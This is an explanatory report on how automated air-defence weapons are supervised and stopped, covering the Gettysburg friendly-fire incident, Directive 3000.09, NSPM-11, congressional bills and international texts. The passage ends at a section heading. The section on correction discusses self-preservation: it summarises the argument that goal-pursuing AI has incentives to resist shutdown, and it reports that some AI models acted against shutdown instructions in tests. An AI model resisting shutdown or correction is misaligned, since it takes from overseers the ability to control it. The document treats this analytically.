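# What deactivation and disengagement requirements achieve for automated weapons in practice

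## How automated weapons are supervised and stopped

An automated weapon is one that, once activated, can carry out some or all of the steps of detecting, selecting and engaging a target without further human action. The most familiar kind is the air defence system, which uses radar to find aircraft and missiles and shoots them down. At least 89 armed forces have such systems, according to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute count cited in *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of how people and machines share the work of air defence. Other automated weapons include rapid-fire guns on warships, mines, and loitering munitions, which are small aircraft that circle over an area and dive onto a target.

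An automated weapon can use force against a person or object that its commander or operator did not mean to attack, which is called an unintended engagement. Armed forces and governments address this risk partly by requiring that people be able to stop the weapon. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 includes such a rule, and states have debated human control over weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014.

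Disengagement stops an attack on a particular target while the weapon stays in operation, whereas deactivation switches off the weapon or its ability to fire. If a ship under attack deactivates its defences to spare one friendly aircraft, it also stops defending itself against everything else in the air.

### One engagement, from radar contact to impact

The US Navy cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea on the night of 21 to 22 December 2024. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* report the findings of the Navy's investigation. The engagement went through the steps listed in the U.S. Army's field manual *Army Air and Missile Defense Operations* (2020), for which the other services have similar terms. Crews watch the airspace, detect an object, track and identify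 it, work out what it threatens, assign a weapon to it, engage, and assess the result.

A person can halt an automated engagement at four points, the first of which is before the weapon is activated. A weapon on standby has power but cannot fire until someone changes its state, so a commander who doubts the air picture can leave it on standby. That was hardly an option for the cruiser Gettysburg, which was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts. The Houthi movement in Yemen had responded to an American strike that evening with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles.

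Two Super Hornet jets were returning to the carrier. They appeared as "unknown" on the screens of Gettysburg's crew, who then mistook the first for a Houthi cruise missile. Between detection and launch, someone still had to decide to fire, and the captain did. The investigators judged his decision wrong "when measured against the totality of information available" to him.

After launch, an attack can be stopped only by diverting, disarming or destroying the munition in flight, which is called an abort. The ship's SM-2, a surface-to-air missile, climbed, passed the top of its arc and turned toward the jet. The two airmen had watched the launch and assumed that the ship was shooting at a drone. When the missile turned, they realized they were the target, and they ejected shortly before it struck. They could not abort the missile themselves and could at most have asked for an abort by radio.

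The last point at which an engagement can be stopped is between shots, when stopping can still protect the next target but not an aircraft already hit. Within about a minute of its first shot, Gettysburg fired a second SM-2, at the other Super Hornet, and the missile missed by one or two plane lengths. The crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it.

The length of that last gap depends on the method of fire. In what the U.S. Army calls shoot-look-shoot, the crew or the system evaluates the first shot before firing another. In a ripple, two or more missiles launch at predetermined intervals. In a salvo, two missiles launch almost together from different launchers, and commanders choose this method when there is no time to evaluate the first shot before firing the second. The gap therefore tends to close in fast, crowded engagements, when a crew also has the least time to check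 its picture of the situation.

### Who fires: the operating modes

People can control an automated weapon in three ways, often described as having a human in, on or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, the most restrictive arrangement, a person must approve each shot. With a human on the loop, also called supervisory control, the weapon acts while a person watches and can intervene to veto an engagement that would otherwise go ahead. With a human out of the loop, the least restrictive arrangement, the weapon acts alone, and people influence it only through the settings they gave it beforehand.

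An operator can supervise an automated weapon by approving each shot or by vetoing shots it would otherwise take. The two can look alike when everything works, since the same person may sit at the same console. But if the operator is distracted or the radio fails, the weapon will hold its fire only if it needs approval.

Patriot, a ground-based US system that fires guided missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles, can launch with or without an operator's order. A 1987 U.S. Army manual described it as the Army's first fully automated air defence artillery system and listed two separate choices of mode. Engagement could be automatic or semiautomatic, and identification could be automatic or manual. In semiautomatic engagement an operator must order each launch, whereas in automatic engagement the system launches unless an operator prevents it. Because the modes are chosen separately, a crew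 may order every launch by hand but rely on the computer to identify the radar track. The computer's classification then largely determines whether the crew fires.

Aegis, the combat system on US cruisers and destroyers including Gettysburg, connects a ship's radars, computers and missile launchers. Crews can make each firing decision themselves or load criteria under which the system fires unless someone stops it. The system did not fire on its own when the Super Hornet was lost, because Gettysburg's captain decided to engage, but human approval gives little protection when the person approving believes false information on the screen.

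Phalanx is a radar-directed 20-millimetre gun that serves as a ship's last defence against incoming missiles. The US Army has a land-based version for use against rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs. In automatic mode, Phalanx searches for targets, tracks them and fires without an order for each one. A crew member can still order it to hold fire, but by then the targets are so close and fast that the gun is almost operating alone.

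Bode and Watts think that supervision of this kind has become hollow. They catalogued 28 air defence systems and closely examined four that had brought down civilian or friendly military aircraft. They argue that as machines took over more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision, which left them with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". They dispute the usual view that air defence poses no great problem because the systems work under strict limits. Their cases show how supervision breaks down but not how often, because Bode and Watts chose systems that had failed, and there is no crash to investigate when an operator stops an engagement in time.

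Military doctrine has "modes of control" too, and here the vocabulary invites a mistake, because the Army's modes describe relations between headquarters and firing units. In the centralised mode a higher headquarters must authorise each engagement. In the decentralised mode it monitors the units and steps in by exception, which amounts to a veto held by one group of people over another. "Autonomous operations" begin when a unit has lost voice, data link and chat with every headquarters above it. The unit's commander then takes full responsibility and goes on under the existing rules and the last directives received. An order to stop cannot reach such a unit, and the loss of contact does not in itself silence its launchers. (Designers of unmanned craft face a related choice about what the machine does when its radio link fails.)

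### The orders that stop fire

A supervisor who wants to stop a shot at a distance has to give an order. The US services have a small set of fire control orders for this, which direct or inhibit firing one engagement at a time. The U.S. Army defines three that stop something:

| Order | What it stops | Missiles already in flight | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Firing, as an emergency measure | The unit must keep them from intercepting, if technically possible | To protect friendly aircraft and spare neutral ones |
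| Cease fire, or cease engagement | The firing sequence against one designated target; the unit may go on tracking it | They may continue to intercept | To keep two or more weapon systems from engaging the same target |
| Engage hold | Automatic engagement of one specified target | They may continue to intercept | To prevent a redundant engagement while another is under way |

Engage hold applies only to Patriot and THAAD (a longer-range system against ballistic missiles), and only in automatic mode. In practice, it is an order that acts as the veto. The U.S. Army's *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022) has the same definitions of hold fire and cease fire but does not list engage hold among its primary orders.

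Two of the three orders exist mainly to avoid wasting missiles. Only "hold fire" is mainly meant to protect friends and neutrals, and it is the only one that applies to a missile already launched. "Cease fire", the phrase most people would shout on seeing a mistake, does not stop that missile. An officer who has just learned that the target is friendly must therefore choose the right order to stop the engagement.

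"Weapons hold", which is also easily confused with similar terms, is a weapons control status that a commander sets for an area and a period. Under weapons hold, units may fire only in self-defence or on orders from above. Under weapons tight, the normal status, they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile, and under weapons free they may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. A status applies to engagements that have not begun and does not give a person control over a particular shot.

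Authority over these orders follows the same chain of command as authority over fires in general. It starts with the area air defence commander, usually the officer who runs the air campaign for the whole theatre, who may delegate it to regional and sector commanders and down to battalions and batteries. In short-range units it can go as low as the leader of a single team. A fire control officer from the air defence artillery sits beside the commander who holds the authority, with a display of the air picture and voice and data lines to the battalions. This officer's tasks include helping to prevent attacks on friendly aircraft. In the firing unit's control centre, making engagement decisions and carrying them out are separate functions, though one person may do both when the pace allows.

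The order travels by voice or electronically. Patriot engagements of aircraft typically depend on orders sent over both voice and data links. The services share a vocabulary for spoken messages. The Air Land Sea Space Application Center, which writes manuals common to all the services, revised that vocabulary in *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (2025). Army units also plan primary, alternate, contingency and emergency means of communication, so that the failure of one does not cut them off.

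The Army judges that short-range weapons such as the land-based Phalanx and Avenger, a vehicle that carries Stinger missiles, must fire too quickly to wait for permission through the chain of command. It therefore delegates the decision to fire to the lowest level. A distant commander can still set the status and rules for these weapons, but stopping an individual shot is up to the people beside them.

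These definitions change as doctrine is revised. Most of them come from a joint publication whose new edition appeared in April 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*. The Army replaced its 2020 manual in 2025. Zhang and Yu (2026) compared the two editions in *Development Trend of U.S. Army Air and Missile Defense Operations* and found that the newer one puts more emphasis on distributed and networked operations. If sensors and launchers in different places work as one network, more people may be able to see an error, and a stop order will depend more on the links between the sensors and launchers.

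### Aborting a missile in flight

Whether hold fire is "technically possible" for a missile in flight depends mostly on how much support the missile needs after launch. The 2020 manual distinguishes weapons that need support from a sensor during flight, such as Patriot, from "fire and forget" weapons, such as the shoulder-launched Stinger, which homes on its target unaided. A missile's dependence on its launcher is a drawback in combat because it ties up a radar, but it is also the crew's only means of aborting the missile after launch.

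In the last part of their flight, most versions of the SM-2 missile home in on radar energy that the ship beams at the target and the target reflects. If the crew switches off the beam or turns it away, the missile loses the reflection it steers by. Older Patriot missiles depend even more on the ground. In track-via-missile guidance, the missile relays the reflections to a computer on the ground, which works out the steering commands and sends them back. Newer Patriot interceptors carry their own radar seeker and can finish the last seconds without this help, which makes them better weapons but leaves the crew less able to stop them by cutting off guidance.

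After the crew withdraws guidance, the missile keeps flying with a live warhead until it hits something, falls, or destroys itself. In command destruction, a radio signal from the ground blows the missile up by setting off a charge or the warhead. This requires a receiver on board, a working link, and enough distance between the missile and the aircraft the crew is trying to save, because fragments can bring down an aircraft too. Fragments also fall on whatever is below.

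Diversion sends the munition somewhere harmless. The operator of a laser-guided missile can move the laser spot from the target to empty ground, and the missile will follow if it has enough speed and height to turn. Some cruise missiles and loitering munitions accept a new destination by radio. Disarming acts on the fuze so that the warhead does not explode, but the munition stays on its flight path, and a heavy object at high speed can still do plenty of damage. Shells can't be diverted or disarmed after firing, so a stop order to Phalanx affects only the rounds still in the gun.

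The second aircraft appears to have survived because Gettysburg's second missile missed, not because the ship's crew stopped it. In the fuller accounts, published by Marine Corps Times and The War Zone, the pilot lit the afterburners, the missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed behind the jet and ended in the sea. Neither account credits the crew with stopping the missile. The Washington Times (2025) reported that it "deactivated before impact", which could suggest that somebody on the ship intervened.

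### The stopping sequence

Stopping an automated weapon after an error takes six steps: the error must be sensed and noticed, someone must decide to stop the weapon and give the order, and the order must reach the weapon and take effect. All six must be completed before impact, and the time available varies greatly from weapon to weapon. If any step fails, the others cannot make up for it.

Even an alert supervisor can't detect a mistake, and so has no reason to step in, unless some signal contradicts it. For aircraft, the most important signal comes from identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. A missing answer doesn't prove that an aircraft is hostile, since a friendly transponder or the ship's own equipment may have failed. Link 16, the data network through which US ships and aircraft share their positions, provides a second check.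 Both systems had been failing on Gettysburg in the preceding weeks.

A signal helps only if people notice it, which requires a display that makes contradictions visible, attention to spare, and knowledge of which instruments to distrust. The sailors on watch in Gettysburg did not know that their identification friend or foe (IFF) system was out of order, so they could have mistaken a missing reply for information about the target. The strike group's staff first saw a sign of trouble when their military lawyer noticed "blue tracks", the marking for friendly forces, on what others had identified as a cruise missile.

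Deciding whether to stop an attack is harder than it looks afterwards, because a wrong stop can also kill people. If the contact is a cruise missile, the officer who calls off the shot may lose the ship. Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control at this point: operators must understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, understand the situation around them, and be able to question the machine's output instead of over-trusting it. They list the possibility to abort after these, with an "of course". That order seems right for the deciding step, because a stop button is of little use to a person who has no grounds for pressing it. It applies less to the later steps, where someone may know that the shot is wrong and still be unable to prevent it.

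Ordering a halt requires a person who has the authority to stop the engagement, knows they have it, and knows which order to give. In the Gettysburg case, a voice on the radio circuit said "Stop shooting at us". The investigators found that for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the battle watch captain gave no order to break engage, hold fire or cease fire, even though word of a possible friendly-fire incident was spreading.

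An order must then reach the weapon, which requires a working link and someone listening at the other end. The War Zone reports that calls to cease fire went ignored or unheard that night. It helps a control room to distinguish the two, because an unheard call suggests a problem with equipment or noise, while an ignored one suggests a problem with training or trust. A data link avoids the noise but can fail in other ways, and the receiving console must still accept the order and show the sender that it arrived.

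In the last step, the command to stop takes physical effect. The launcher has to cancel a launch already under way, the gun has to stop firing, or the missile has to respond to one of the means of abort. Engineers can measure this step in advance, and it is what people tend to mean when they ask whether a weapon has an off switch. A fast response at this step does not make up for the minutes that passed before anyone tried to stop the weapon.

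### Resisting correction and failing to correct

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2015) defines an AI system as corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite the default incentives for rational agents to resist shutdown or changes to their preferences. A system that pursues almost any goal will achieve less of it once switched off, so a capable enough system has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, even if nobody designed it to want to survive.

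The paper "Corrigibility" lists four requirements for a corrigible system. It should tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It should not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report the damage. It should also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems. The paper examines a proposal to compensate the system for a shutdown so exactly that it gains nothing by preventing one, but such a system also gains nothing by keeping the shutdown button working. The paper found no design that met all its requirements.

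The software in Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx does not resist shutdown, because it has no goal that a shutdown would block and cannot plan around a supervisor. When one of these weapons completes a mistaken attack, a step in stopping it has failed. A sensor may have given no warning, nobody may have noticed the mistake, the order to stop may have come late or never, or the missile may have been beyond recall. Some AI models have acted against shutdown instructions in tests, which is a reason to distinguish these failures from resistance to shutdown as armed forces bring such models into weapons.

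For weapons in service, the useful measure is operational corrigibility, the degree to which people can stop or correct a fielded system in the time and conditions of its use. It can be close to zero even when the system does not resist correction. For example, no one can stop a Stinger missile in flight. If a machine does resist, designers have to change its goals or capabilities. If it complies but people fail to correct it in time, the remedy is to make changes to sensors, displays, training, authority and communication links, or to keep the weapon in a mode where it fires only if an operator approves.

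## What directives, laws and treaties require

In 2012, the United States became the first country to publish a detailed policy on automated weapons (Human Rights Watch, 2023). Its replacement, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, took effect on 25 January 2023. The directive requires that people be able to stop a weapon in some circumstances and that the weapon stop itself in others. It gives no figure for how quickly a stop must work or how often it may fail.

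### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive's categories roughly match having a human in, on or out of the loop. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Autonomous weapons select their own targets. They include operator-supervised weapons, whose operators can still end an engagement. The directive does not apply to mines, which have separate treaty rules, or to unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers, unarmed craft and cyber capabilities.

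Four of its provisions deal with stopping:

| Provision | What must stop | Who stops it | How quickly | How officials check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time and area limits | An engagement that the weapon cannot complete within the limits its commander intended | The weapon, which may instead obtain further input from an operator | No figure | Testing, plus a design review for weapons that need senior approval |
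| Interface | "System functions" | Trained operators | No figure | A review before fielding, for weapons that need senior approval |
| "Governable" principle | AI that shows unintended behaviour after deployment | Not specified | No figure | Officials are to write testable requirements |
| Definition of an operator-supervised weapon | An engagement, including one that results from a fault | An operator | Before "unacceptable levels of damage occur" | No specific check |

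Because the rule on time and area limits makes the weapon stop itself, it can protect people even when nobody is watching or the radio has failed. The area limit is new in the 2023 version. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. (Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, led the working group that drafted the 2012 version.)

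A weapon can check time and area limits with a clock and a position fix, but detecting that an attack no longer matches the commander's intention is much harder. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. The drones could be within their permitted area and time and still be carrying out an attack that nobody approved.

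The interface rule calls for "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions". A checklist that takes a minute to complete might satisfy it, even on a weapon whose engagements last seconds. The same paragraph calls for transparent feedback on the weapon's status. Gettysburg's watch team lacked this kind of information about its identification equipment.

The "Governable" principle, one of the AI ethics principles the Pentagon adopted in February 2020, requires AI capabilities to have "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This is the directive's most explicit requirement for an off switch, but it applies only to AI. An older air defence system that follows fixed rules may contain nothing the Pentagon would class as AI, in which case the principle does not cover it.

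The directive comes closest to setting a deadline in its definition of an operator-supervised weapon, which requires that operators be able to intervene before unacceptable damage occurs. However, the definition only determines which category a weapon belongs to. A weapon that acts too quickly for its operator to stop it would count as fully autonomous. The directive does not ban such weapons, but most of them need approval from senior officials.

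The directive also accepts some weapons that nobody can stop after launch. "Fire and forget" missiles count as semi-autonomous if an operator selected the target. The Department of Defense relies on procedures to make it likely that only the selected target is in view when the missile's seeker switches on. These procedures also make a hit more likely when the operator has selected the wrong aircraft.

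### Judgement before launch and control after it

The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the requirement means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. A commander can therefore meet the requirement before launch even with no means of intervening afterwards.

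Human Rights Watch objected that the 2023 revision deleted several references to "control", a word that US diplomats had repeatedly opposed in international talks. A Pentagon official explained that the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgement. Human Rights Watch prefers "control" because it covers both the mental decision and the physical act. That preference seems right for stopping a weapon, since an operator who correctly judges that an attack is a mistake still needs a way to end it. But the deleted phrase that Human Rights Watch quotes concerned "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", meaning hijacking, so deleting it did not remove a duty to give operators a way to end an attack. The new directive still requires protection against interference by outsiders.

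Human Rights Watch also feared that a new definition of "unintended engagement" would leave out harm to people and objects near the target. That fear looks overstated, because the definition includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage.

### When the radio link fails

An operator cannot control a weapon that has lost its radio link. The Department of Defense's policy *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required designers to ensure that, if communications degraded or failed, semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned craft would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected.

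The 2023 directive has no such rule and mentions "communications degradation" only as a possible cause of failure. The omission may matter less than it seems, because a drone that starts choosing its own targets when the link fails is an autonomous weapon under the 2023 definitions and needs senior approval unless an exemption applies. Senior officials could also approve exceptions to the old rule. But designers no longer have an explicit instruction about this. Neither version requires a way to recall a weapon that loses its link and continues toward a target an operator selected earlier.

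### Tests, exemptions and waivers

The 2012 policy was meant to "ensure" that weapons behaved as intended, whereas the 2023 directive aims for "sufficient confidence" that they will. Scharre calls this a softer requirement. The directive also has a new definition of failure, under which minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Some allowance for unintended engagements is unavoidable, since the only way to rule them out is never to fire. The directive gives no figure for "acceptable" levels. It has the under secretary for research and engineering oversee "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", which Scharre expected would help to settle how safe an autonomous weapon has to be.

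Testing must be realistic and take account of what an enemy might do. Before a weapon that needs senior approval enters service, reviewers must verify that its operators have clear procedures for deactivating its functions. Testers must also have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Reprogramming can prevent later mistakes but is unlikely to stop one in progress. The directive does not require testers to measure how long a weapon takes to stop after an operator orders it to.

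Many of the weapons that give operators the least time to stop them are exempt from senior review. The exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment such as missiles and aircraft, not people. This appears to include Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx in their automatic modes. The directive's design and testing rules still apply to these weapons, but the three senior officials who must approve other autonomous weapons do not have to check compliance.

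The 2023 directive widened this exemption. Previously it covered only weapons that defended manned bases and platforms and were located with the people they protected. Scharre points out that people on site could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The exemption now also covers weapons that defend a base remotely over a network and weapons that protect unmanned vehicles and vessels. If one of these malfunctions, there may be nobody close enough to shut it down by hand, so stopping it would depend on a communications link.

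The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The three approving officials could request a waiver under the 2012 text, and any one of them can under the 2023 text. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

It is hard to tell whether senior review has ever made a weapon easier to stop. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that, after the Pentagon revised the directive, a spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Congress now requires annual reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal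 autonomous weapons.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which covers the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon must then review the directive every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that the directive has never before had a fixed revision cycle.

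The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, three months after the deadline. It may have made a revision without publishing it, but the defence secretary must tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to combine the military's separate drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command is meant to begin operating by October 2027. The Pentagon is preparing to field unmanned weapons on a much larger scale while the 2023 directive remains the public standard for stopping them.

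The memorandum requires that all AI adopted for national security be "controllable", which the White House defines as the ability to monitor a system's actions and their results, and to take "corrective action" when necessary. Monitoring covers the early steps of the stopping sequence, but "corrective action" is looser than the directive's "disengage or deactivate". It could mean stopping an attack within seconds or retraining a model the following month.

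The update could also extend the rules beyond the weapon. Just Security notes that AI already advises on steps in an attack that come before anyone aims or fires, and that it is unclear how the directive applies to AI agents that plan operations. CSIS would go further and treat the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. These proposals matter for deactivation because a weapon that works perfectly can still be given a wrong target from a faulty list. Early in the 2026 war in Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. An off switch on the weapon would not have helped, because nobody would have had a reason to use it.

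### The dispute over supplier-held switches

The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that US forces depend on, or block its use, without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, although they can grant waivers of up to a year.

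This clause followed a dispute with Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude. Early in 2026 the Pentagon's leadership ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Anthropic rejected contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. In February and March the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company. US forces were relying on Claude at the time. According to NOTUS, Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US operation in Iran.

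The government's argument is about wartime reliability and the chain of command. The White House wants forces to have "full confidence that those tools will be available when they matter most", and a supplier that cuts off access during a battle could get people killed. Commanders, unlike a company's executives, answer to elected leaders for how they use force. A remote switch also raises a security concern, since an enemy who broke into the supplier's systems might be able to use it.

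However, a supplier may know its model's weaknesses better than the buyer does. The Congressional Research Service stresses that US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" is a weak limit on them. Contract terms are therefore among the few restraints that do not depend on the Pentagon's judgement. The ban on unapproved changes could also slow safety work, because a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault in a model already in military use needs the government's approval before making any material change to fix it.

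A supplier-held switch would be a poor way to stop an unintended engagement. The supplier could rarely see the engagement, let alone assess it in time, and cutting off the model would affect every unit using it, including units under attack. The safeguards that Anthropic defended work much earlier, by keeping a model out of a weapon in the first place. The government therefore has the stronger case on the narrow question of who should be able to halt an attack in progress. But operators would still need a way to do so, and the memorandum provides for this only through a loose requirement of controllability.

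### Objections and proposals in Congress

Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum. He listed the ability to terminate engagements among the current directive's safeguards and warned that a hasty revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also argued that the United States could lose the use of bases or airspace in allied countries after such an incident, which would give an adversary a motive to provoke one by manipulating a poorly tested weapon. He asked six questions, on topics including friendly fire, enemy manipulation and briefing allies, but none about how operators would stop a weapon. He requested answers by 26 June and had received no reply when he spoke to NOTUS the week after sending the letter.

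Directive 3000.09 does not require a human operator in the loop, although a Pentagon official told NOTUS that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive defines autonomous weapons as those that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it sets out how officials may approve them. Michael Horowitz, who led the Pentagon's 2023 revision of the directive, was less worried than Gallego about an update because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons, but he thought Congress should put the human role in decisions about force into law.

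On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, which would turn several of the directive's policies into legal duties. The Arms Control Association reports that weapons would need methods for "intervention or termination", fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control, and adequate monitoring data for the people in charge. The military would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near-miss records could provide evidence that accident investigations leave out.

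The committee's text largely follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill would require operators to keep "a means for human intervention to disengage or deactivate" weapons that show unintended or illegal behaviour. Approvals would expire after three years. Like the directive, the bill sets no numerical limit on how long a stop may take.

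The exceptions in the Coons–Reed bill are broader than the directive's. The directive exempts operator-supervised defences from senior review but still applies its design and testing rules to them. The bill would exempt the same kind of weapon from all of its policy and requirements, including the duty to provide a means of disengagement. That duty would still apply to Patriot or Phalanx in automatic mode, but only under the Pentagon's own directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite.

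Another exception covers weapons that no operator continuously monitors. The defence secretary could field one after finding it "safer and more reliable" than supervised alternatives, if no congressional defence committee objected within 30 days. The exception evidently rests on the premise that a human supervisor does not always make a weapon safer. That may be true for some tasks, but the comparison would require data on how well supervisors perform, and the bill does not specify how to collect it.

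The defence bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it in June. Both chambers would have to agree on the provisions before they could become law. The draft would give much of the testing to the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation, but the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

### International rules and declarations

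Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The United States has not ratified the protocol. Britain has, but declared that this duty applies only to people with the authority and practical ability to cancel the attack. On that reading, a crew that can abort a missile must do so when it discovers a mistake, but the duty does not require states to buy missiles that can be aborted.

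Two more recent texts resemble the Pentagon's "Governable" principle. NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, which the allies adopted in October 2021, include the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US State Department issued in November 2023, gives disengagement and deactivation as examples of how states might respond to such behaviour. The declaration is not legally binding. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, according to the Congressional Research Service. Neither text sets a time limit or a test for disengaging or deactivating a system.

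British policy gives officials more room to decide case by case. Joint Service Publication 936, the Ministry of Defence's policy on dependable AI, calls for "appropriate human oversight", according to a comparison of allied standards on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website. A wider British policy document aims for meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". Either an operator with a stop button or a planner who set the weapon's limits the day before could provide that involvement.

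In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, China described the "unacceptable" autonomous weapons that it thinks should be illegal. They have five characteristics. They are lethal, human control is absent throughout the task, nobody can terminate them once they have started, their effects are indiscriminate, and they can evolve through learning beyond human expectations. The natural reading is that a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable. On that reading, the category is so narrow that hardly any military would want a weapon in it, and adding any off switch, however slow, would take a weapon out of it.

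The same paper sets a much stricter standard for acceptable weapons, requiring that people be able to suspend them "at any time". Taken literally, this is the most demanding timing rule in any of these texts and would exclude every missile that its crew cannot abort. China did not explain how a state could show that a weapon meets this standard.

The talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have focused more on limits that commanders set in advance. In 2023 the expert group agreed that states should, where necessary, limit a weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation. These limits resemble the time and area rule in Directive 3000.09 and share its main advantage of working without a radio link or an alert supervisor. In September 2025, 42 states issued a joint statement in favour of "meaningful human control", a phrase that could also cover the period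 after launch.

The United Nations had hoped for a binding treaty by 2026, but that July Just Security judged the core goals still unmet, partly because governments disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. The expert group's mandate called for a report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The convention works by consensus, so every member state has a veto, and the United States has long preferred voluntary commitments to a new treaty.

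## How much time there is to stop an engagement

Directives and treaties do not specify how quickly an operator must be able to stop a weapon. The time available depends on the target's speed and the sensors' range, and can be calculated with simple arithmetic. Even operators who act in time sometimes stop correct shots as well as mistaken ones, so a second calculation is needed to determine when a veto does more good than harm.

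### The window before firing

A crew that detects an approaching object can hold its fire for a while, but only until the object is too close to shoot down. The time available is:

time window = (detection range − last useful firing range) ÷ closing speed

The last useful firing range is how close the object can get before the weapon must fire to have a fair chance of destroying it in time. Suppose a ship detects a missile at 24 km and must fire by the time the missile is 3 km away. It covers those 21 km in 70 seconds at 300 metres per second, or in about 23 seconds at 900. If stopping the engagement takes 45 seconds, from sensing an error to the order taking effect, the crew has 25 seconds to spare against the slower missile but finishes about 22 seconds too late against the faster one.

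These speeds are close to those of real missiles. According to War on the Rocks' *Red Sky in Morning*, the Exocet missiles that hit the US frigate Stark in 1987 took almost two minutes to cover 20 nautical miles, an average of a little over 300 metres per second. The Russian Kalibr could cover the same distance in 45 seconds, at more than 800 metres per second. A detection range of 24 km is also plausible for a sea-skimming missile, because the curve of the Earth hides it from a radar about 16 metres above the sea until it is that close.

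The object may be a friendly aircraft, which is when stopping the engagement matters. A jet slowing to 100 metres per second would take three and a half minutes to cross the same 21 km, but a crew that has mistaken it for a missile may not use all that time. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had about a minute to decide.

The formula gives the longest time a crew could wait, but a weapon in automatic mode may fire much sooner. Boord and Hoffman's *Missile Defense Problem* uses a reaction time of 10 seconds between detection and launch in a textbook example. A system that fires 10 seconds after detection would launch long before a 45-second stopping sequence ended, even against the slower missile. Crews making the decision themselves may also have little time. CBS News' *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission* reports that destroyer crews in the Red Sea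 often had only seconds to decide whether to engage.

### Ways to gain time

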